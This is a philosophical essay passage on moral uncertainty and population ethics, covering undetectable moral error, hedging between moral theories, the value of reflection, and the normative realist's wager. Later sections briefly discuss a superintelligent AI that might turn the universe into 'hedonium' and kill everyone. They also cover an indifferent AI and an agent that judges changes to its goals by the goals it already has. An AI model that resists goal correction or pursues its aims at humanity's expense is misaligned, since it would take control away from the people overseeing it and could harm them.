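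So moral arguments can change what people do, at least for a while, although the effect was modest. The experiment doesn't show that people respond to moral truth, because an equally persuasive class in favor of eating meat might also have changed what people did, whichever side is right.

These studies also provide little evidence about whether a civilization would act on a moral discovery. An ethicist who can't give up bacon might still vote to ban factory farms, since a law would bind everyone and wouldn't depend on her willpower. The ten billion would only need to repeal a rule. But they would have to do it for people who don't exist and whom they have never seen suffer, whereas the students could see animals suffer.

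People in the distant future might also be able to change their own motives. They could make themselves act on whatever they concluded was best, or make sure that no argument ever disturbed them. We can't infer from a survey of professors which they would choose. Someone who already wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, has a reason to strengthen that desire, but someone without it has no obvious reason to acquire it.

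### Whether wealth would help

Forethought doubts that getting richer would make it much easier for people to be good. The argument that it would is that most people want only so much food and comfort for themselves, so if they had millions of times more money and cared even slightly about others, they might give nearly all of it away. But Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, since a person might want to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps.

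A hundred times as many people could live just as well in the small civilization, so wealth is not the obstacle. Its people would have to change their opinion, but they would not have to give up anything else.

Differences in growth could also change which values prevail. People who believe in saving for the future, or in having large families, may come to own more or have more descendants than everyone else. This could spread the total view without anyone being persuaded of it. But the same process would spread a false view that encouraged large families just as well, and in the small civilization, the population rule stops it.

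### How one mistake could cost almost everything

Reflective people would probably agree about many things, but in *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that getting even one question wrong could matter enormously. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, very happy and at peace. Such a society might still mistreat digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences or misunderstand what makes a life go well. On the total view, it could also be far too small, since some 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach.

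They suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product than a sum. Suppose it depends on five factors, each between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

If the small civilization scores 1 on four of these and 0.01 on scale, its average score is about 0.8, but its value is only 0.01. If all five scores are random and independent, the expected value of the future is about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least 0.48. Only about 1.5% reach half of that.

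These figures depend on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one right might do well on the others too. If all five scores were always equal, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high. If value were instead a sum, with each factor contributing equally, failing completely on one would remove only a fifth of the possible value. On the average view, scale isn't one of the factors.

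Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures come close to the best, and "fussy" if few do. They think most plausible views are fussy, including many that put a limit on how good things can get. If the limit applies to the whole universe, for example, humanity may affect such a small part of the total that every extra galaxy of happy people matters almost as much as the last. But some views set a low limit on what humanity itself can add, and these may be easier to satisfy. So the claim that one mistake could ruin the future is partly a moral claim, and people might still disagree about it too after reflection.

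### An estimate and some replies

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill said that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised this to about 10% after hearing some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them further. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he calls the latest figure his best guess. It is based on how strong he judges the arguments to be, and nobody has measured anything that could confirm it. He is hopeful partly because, even if only some people find the right view, they might be able to trade with everyone else.

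The estimate also doesn't show how likely undetectable moral error is. An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best future and a 93% chance of one worth nothing, or a future certain to be worth 7% of the best one. Either way, the missing value might be due to selfishness, conflict or mistakes that people could have corrected, as well as to mistakes that no one could recognize.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader accepts that the best futures are a narrow target but doubts that people should aim for it. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that they will probably miss. The reader would rather think of society as a ship on a sea with better and worse regions, and improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards the better ones. This approach would make sense for poverty or disease, where people can tell when things are improving. It would help less with population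 if the total view is true but no one can see that it is, because contented people would have no reason to think they should aim for a different future.

In the same thread, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible. Its joy and freedom would still be real. On the total view's count, the small civilization contains 10¹⁷ good lives, about a million times as many as there have been so far. Someone can regret the lives it never created without valuing the lives it does contain any less.

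## Whether an undetectable error can bear on any choice made now

Before the small civilization adopted its population rule, its people had to vote on it. Suppose they knew that they might be wrong about population and that no one would ever be able to tell. Any evidence they had about which moral theory is true could still guide their votes, even if they would never get more. People often have to act without ever learning whether they were right. A doctor treating a traveler who leaves the country the next day, for example, relies on the evidence available at the time. But if the ten billion had no such evidence at all, their possible errors might cancel out.

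### Whether the possible errors cancel out

Greaves's *Cluelessness* examines a similar problem about the consequences of ordinary acts. Helping the old lady across the road in the earlier example can change who is born later and even lead to a dictatorship. These effects almost certainly don't cancel out. If 10,000 effects each make the world better or worse by the same amount, independently and with equal chances, the expected size of their total is about 80 times that of a single effect. So nobody can know whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

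Helping the old lady might lead to a dictatorship, but so might refusing, and there is no reason to think either is more likely to do so. These effects cancel out in expectation, so someone deciding whether to help can ignore them and consider only the benefit to her.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when their evidence favors none of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives a credence of one half in red, while dividing them into ten colors gives one tenth. Greaves thinks this is a reason to limit the principle rather than abandon it, since anyone would give equal credence to heads and tails for an unfamiliar coin. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited (2019)* argues that her distinction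 between cases where the principle applies and cases where it doesn't fails, so cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

The opposite of the total view would be a theory on which every happy life makes the world worse by as much as the total view says it makes it better. If people had no more reason to believe one than the other, the two would cancel out and neither would affect the vote. But the average view implies that adding people at the same level of welfare makes no difference, so it doesn't cancel out the total view, and someone divided between the two should expect growth to be an improvement. Whether the possible errors cancel out depends on which theories are on the list, just as someone's credence that a book is red depends on how they list the colors.

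Hardly anyone would include the opposite of the total view on a list of moral theories to consider, because it seems absurd that happiness could be bad. But that is a moral intuition, so someone who thinks moral intuitions aren't evidence can't use it to exclude the theory. She also has to consider a theory on which burns are good. For her, opposing theories may balance exactly, but they would do so on every moral question, including whether to treat a burn, so the balance gives her no special reason to ignore undetectable errors.

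Most people are not in her position, because they think there are real arguments for and against the total view. Greaves calls cases like this complex, meaning that there is some reason to think each option is better overall, but it is unclear how to weigh those reasons. Greaves's main example is a charity that protects children from malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the population, and the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. No plausible principle requires equal credence in both sides whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

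Greaves explores the idea that people in complex cases should have a range of credences instead of a single one. Suppose that growing a hundredfold would lower everyone's welfare by a third. Growth would then raise the value of the future from 0.01 to 0.67 on the total view, but lower it from 1 to 0.67 on the average view. It has the higher expected value if the credence in the total view is above about 0.34. If the evidence supports any credence between 0.2 and 0.6, some of these credences favor growth and others favor the rule.

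A liberal principle would allow either vote, a strict one would allow neither, and a third implies that there is no fact about whether either is permissible. Greaves thinks the third best captures the discomfort these choices can cause, which a choice between two identical bales of hay would not. She also points out that people choose careers and decide whether to have children on equally inconclusive grounds, and few are paralyzed. The ten billion would find the vote hard because the total view might be true, so the possibility of error already bears on their choice.

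### Choosing with the evidence there is

Suppose people do settle on precise credences, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three moral theories, and will never get any more evidence. A future built for one theory is worth 1 if that theory is true and 0 if either of the others is.

| What people do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build for the likeliest theory | 0.5 |
| Divide resources in proportion to credence, if value is linear in resources | 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 |
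| Divide them the same way, if value grows with the square root of resources | 0.5√0.5 + 0.3√0.3 + 0.2√0.2 ≈ 0.61 |
| Build a future worth 0.7 on every theory | 0.7 |

If value is linear in resources, dividing them is a mistake, because each galaxy does the most expected good when given to the likeliest theory. If value grows with the square root of resources, the first few galaxies do most of the good, so it is better to give each theory some. The best option in the table is then a compromise that does fairly well whichever theory is true. Dividing in proportion to credence isn't quite the best split, though. Giving the three theories roughly two thirds, a quarter and a tenth raises the expected value to about 0.62.

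People can choose the compromise without ever finding out which theory is true, so an undetectable moral truth can affect what they do as long as they have some credence in it. They will never know whether the compromise was necessary, but choosing it wouldn't be a mistake even if it wasn't, just as it isn't a mistake to insure a house that never burns down.

The small civilization might give up nothing by hedging, since growth need not lower anyone's welfare. If its people take only the total and average views seriously, growth is enormously better on the total view and no worse on the average view. They should then vote against the rule even if their credence in the total view is only 0.001, although at that credence the rule would fall far short of an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition. The vote is difficult only if growth has some drawback, such as lower welfare,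 or if they give some credence to a theory on which adding happy people is bad.

### What waiting is worth

Instead of choosing now, people could reflect first. Suppose reflection finds the true theory with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves the likeliest theory in charge. The expected value is then

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*q*.

If *q*, the chance that reflection succeeds, is zero, waiting gains nothing. Reflection does better than the compromise worth 0.7 only if *q* is above 40%. It may be that high if people have merely overlooked a good argument or if somebody is suppressing it. If the error is beyond human reflection, *q* is zero as long as only humans reflect, though other kinds of minds might raise it. If no agent could recognize the error, *q* is zero whoever reflects.

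People can also reflect first and fall back on the compromise if they learn nothing. This is worth 0.7 + 0.3*q*, so if reflection has no downside, it is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success. But humanity could die out during a long reflection. With *q* at 0.1, reflection is worth 0.73, and an extinction risk of just over 4% would cancel the gain. With *q* at zero, reflection wouldn't be worth any extra risk.

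Probably nobody knows what *q* is. Someone who is 90% sure that moral truth is out of reach, and thinks reflection would otherwise find it half the time, should put *q* at 0.05. So a person can be very pessimistic about moral inquiry and still have a reason to continue it. But reflection can also mislead people. If it has a probability *m* of converting everyone to a false theory, and people who learn nothing build for the most likely theory, the expected value of reflection is 0.5 + 0.5*q* − 0.5*m*. Reflection is then better than choosing the most likely theory immediately only if it is more likely to find the truth than to lead people away from it.

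The more likely it is that moral truth is inaccessible, the weaker the case for spending tens of thousands of years looking for it. But that time could also be used to design a good compromise, such as a future worth 0.7 on every moral theory. This might be very hard, and it would take engineering and economics as well as philosophy. So even people who had given up on finding the moral truth would have a reason to look for a good compromise before they fixed anything permanently.

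### Dividing the universe

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a compromise after considering what would happen if we built a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right, and hedonistic utilitarianism were correct. This theory holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might therefore convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

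Bostrom suggests setting aside one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans and other animals, and filling the other hundred billion or so with pleasure. The hedonist would lose only about one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom's aim is to limit how much people sacrifice for morality, but the division is also an excellent hedge between moral theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in hedonistic utilitarianism and 0.5 in a theory on which a single galaxy of flourishing humans is as good as things can get. If each theory's best outcome is worth 1, and giving everything to one theory is worth 0 on the other, then giving everything to either has an expected value of 0.5, while the division has an expected value of almost exactly 1.

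Bostrom's division works so well because a small share of the resources achieves most of what matters under one of the theories. If the hundredth galaxy of flourishing humans were worth as much as the first under that theory, the division would sacrifice nearly all of that value, and the hedge would be no better than building for hedonism alone.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) objects that the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to whether it is right. In his illustration, Bostrom would be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which could be by far the most immoral act in history. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. Häggström admits that he would also prefer to keep the Milky Way, but he doubts that anyone who makes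 this choice is placing great weight on morality.

The objection is strong against someone who knows that hedonism is true, but a person who is hedging doesn't know this, and the humans in the Milky Way may be what matters most. However, her reasoning also depends on scoring each outcome as a fraction of the best possible outcome under each theory. If she counted happy beings instead, one more galaxy of hedonium might outweigh everything the other theory values.

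### Bargaining for a view that no one holds

People who disagree could also reach a division like Bostrom's by trading. Forethought imagines a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to maximize total welfare. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other accessible galaxy, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. A millionaire who loves Roman coins owns only a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins that show Julius Caesar because their owners would rather have his money. Forethought thinks a small group with the correct moral view might achieve a great deal in the same way.

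Groups don't always need to divide resources. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But trade achieves much less when each group wants as many resources as possible for a different purpose. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both value worship but worship different gods. No activity would satisfy both, so each might gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

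Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, a few threats that people carry out could destroy most of the value of the future.

Even without threats, trade wouldn't help the small civilization, because nobody there holds the total view. Someone who did could offer her neighbors something in return for permission to start a new settlement, and people who never come to exist cannot bargain for themselves. Forethought warns of a similar problem if only a few people hold power, since they might all lack the correct view.

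Hedging can secure a share for a moral theory that would get nothing through trade. Suppose all ten billion people have a credence of 0.5 in one theory and 0.2 in the total view, and each of them supports the likelier theory. The total view gets nothing if they bargain only on behalf of the theory they support, but it can get a share if each of them hedges.

But trade and hedging do nothing for a theory that no one has ever thought of. The ten billion understand the total view, so they can give it some credence even if no amount of reflection would show them that it is true. They can't do this for a truth that requires concepts they can't form. They can at most leave some resources unused in case other minds understand what to do with them, which would be pointless if no mind ever could.

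### Who would act on an inert truth

If knowing a moral truth doesn't motivate people, they might know exactly what it requires and still do nothing. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, asks whether a superintelligent AI would do the right thing without anyone building it to. This would require an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and that would compel anyone who discovered it to act on it. Häggström doubts that all these conditions hold. He imagines an AI that wants only to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and still not care.

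The three-theory example shows why the difference between inaccessible and inert truths matters. Let *a* be the probability that people act on the true theory once they have found it, and suppose they otherwise build for the most likely one. Reflection is then worth 0.5 + 0.5*qa*. If *q* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.1, this is 0.54. Making reflection infallible would raise it only to 0.55, whereas raising *a* to 0.9 would raise it to 0.86, so people in this situation would gain much more from stronger motives to act on the true theory than from better reflection.

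People who already want to do whatever is best might therefore try to bind their descendants. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break. Building an AI to do whatever is right would be more direct, since the machine would act even if nobody else wanted to. (Häggström suggests telling such a machine to shut itself down, or do something harmless, if it discovers that there is no objective morality.)

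They would have to do this while they still cared, because people who have lost the desire to do what is right may see no reason to get it back. Häggström explains that an agent usually judges a proposed change to its ultimate goal by the goal it already has. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips.

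Binding later generations is a form of lock-in, so any mistake in the terms could last forever. It also commits people to a moral truth before they know what it is, and if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, it might commit them to their own destruction. Their descendants might have good reason to resent this. The small civilization could take much less risk by adding a clause to its constitution that requires the population to grow if anyone ever proves the total view. The clause might work well if the truth is inert, but if the truth is inaccessible, nobody will ever produce the proof and the clause will have no effect.

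### Theories that share no scale

The calculations so far have put every theory on a common scale from 0 to 1. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that the right way to choose under moral uncertainty depends on whether this can be done. Some theories might only rank the options, and others might also measure how much better one option is than another, but in units that cannot be compared with any other theory's.

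Suppose the third theory in the example has ten times as much at stake as each of the other two. A future built for it then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.5 for the likeliest theory and 1.96 for the compromise, so people should build for the theory they find least likely. If the stakes are the same for all three, they should choose the compromise. Studying each theory separately wouldn't tell them how the stakes compare.

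If the theories only rank the options, there are no expected values to calculate. MacAskill and his coauthors draw an analogy here with social choice, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. One simple method gives each theory a vote weighted by its credence. The compromise would then tie with the future built for the most likely theory, and beat those built for the second and third by 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.2. But a method like this can't distinguish a good compromise from a nearly worthless one. The result would be the same if the compromise were worth 0.01 on every theory instead of 0.7, because each theory would still rank it second.

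This is a serious problem for hedging, but it also arises when errors are detectable. People who expect to learn the moral truth next year still have to compare the theories if they must act today. Their difficulty will end when they learn the truth, while the ten billion would face theirs permanently.

### Betting everything on realism

If attitudes determine moral truth, an error that survives ideal reflection may be impossible, so someone who doubts moral realism might give such errors very little weight. But some philosophers think that nothing matters unless realism is true, and that people should therefore act as if it were true even if it probably isn't. They would give such errors as much weight as a convinced realist does. Carlsmith's *Against the normative realist's wager* criticizes this reasoning as it applies to non-naturalism.

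Carlsmith imagines an angel called Martha, who knows whether non-naturalism is true and offers you a deal. If it is true, she will give you $100. If it is false, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that it is true and a 99% chance that nothing matters. According to the wager, the deal is worth a dollar, because the burning happens only if nothing matters. He thinks accepting would be horrible.

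Martha also offers a choice between two buttons. A red one saves one life if non-naturalism is true, and a blue one saves some number of lives if it is false. Suppose someone has 10% credence in non-naturalism, 1% in a view on which things matter even if non-naturalism is false, and 89% in nihilism, the view that nothing matters. If she ignores the possibility of nihilism, she should press the red button unless the blue one saves at least ten people. So she would turn down a 90% chance of saving nine lives for a 10% chance of saving one. If she also thinks that everything matters ten times as much when non-naturalism is true, the blue button would have to save at least a hundred.

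One problem with the wager is that it assumes people should count only what matters. Carlsmith points out that nihilism doesn't require indifference, since it doesn't require anything. Even if nothing matters, people may still desperately want their children not to burn. He compares the wager to a meeting of three tribes that build temples to the same god. The third tribe has stopped believing in the god but still loves its temples. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the other two tribes' temples if he can burn a thousand of the third tribe's. If the tribes consider only what is good for the god, they will accept. Carlsmith thinks the third tribe's wishes should count too.

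Carlsmith also questions the claim that things matter more if non-naturalism is true. Different moral theories may be hard to compare, but if the total view is true whether or not non-naturalism is, it is natural to say that a life matters the same amount in both cases. And if people may give a theory more weight because it makes morality more imposing, they might have to give even more weight to the theory that morality consists of God's commands. He accepts that the wager is better than despair for someone who would otherwise stop caring about anything.

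The wager could change how the small civilization votes. Suppose its people have a credence of 0.1 in non-naturalism, and a credence in the total view of 0.6 if non-naturalism is true and 0.1 if it is false. Their overall credence in the total view is then 0.15. If growth would reduce everyone's welfare by a third, it is worthwhile only if their credence in the total view is above about 0.34. People who act as if non-naturalism were true would use 0.6 and vote to grow, while people who give each possibility its proper weight would use 0.15 and vote for the rule, because growth would probably take a third of their welfare for nothing.

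But they can reject the wager and still take non-naturalism into account. If growth would leave everyone's welfare unchanged, and the average view is the only rival they take seriously, a credence of 0.15 is more than enough reason to vote against the rule.
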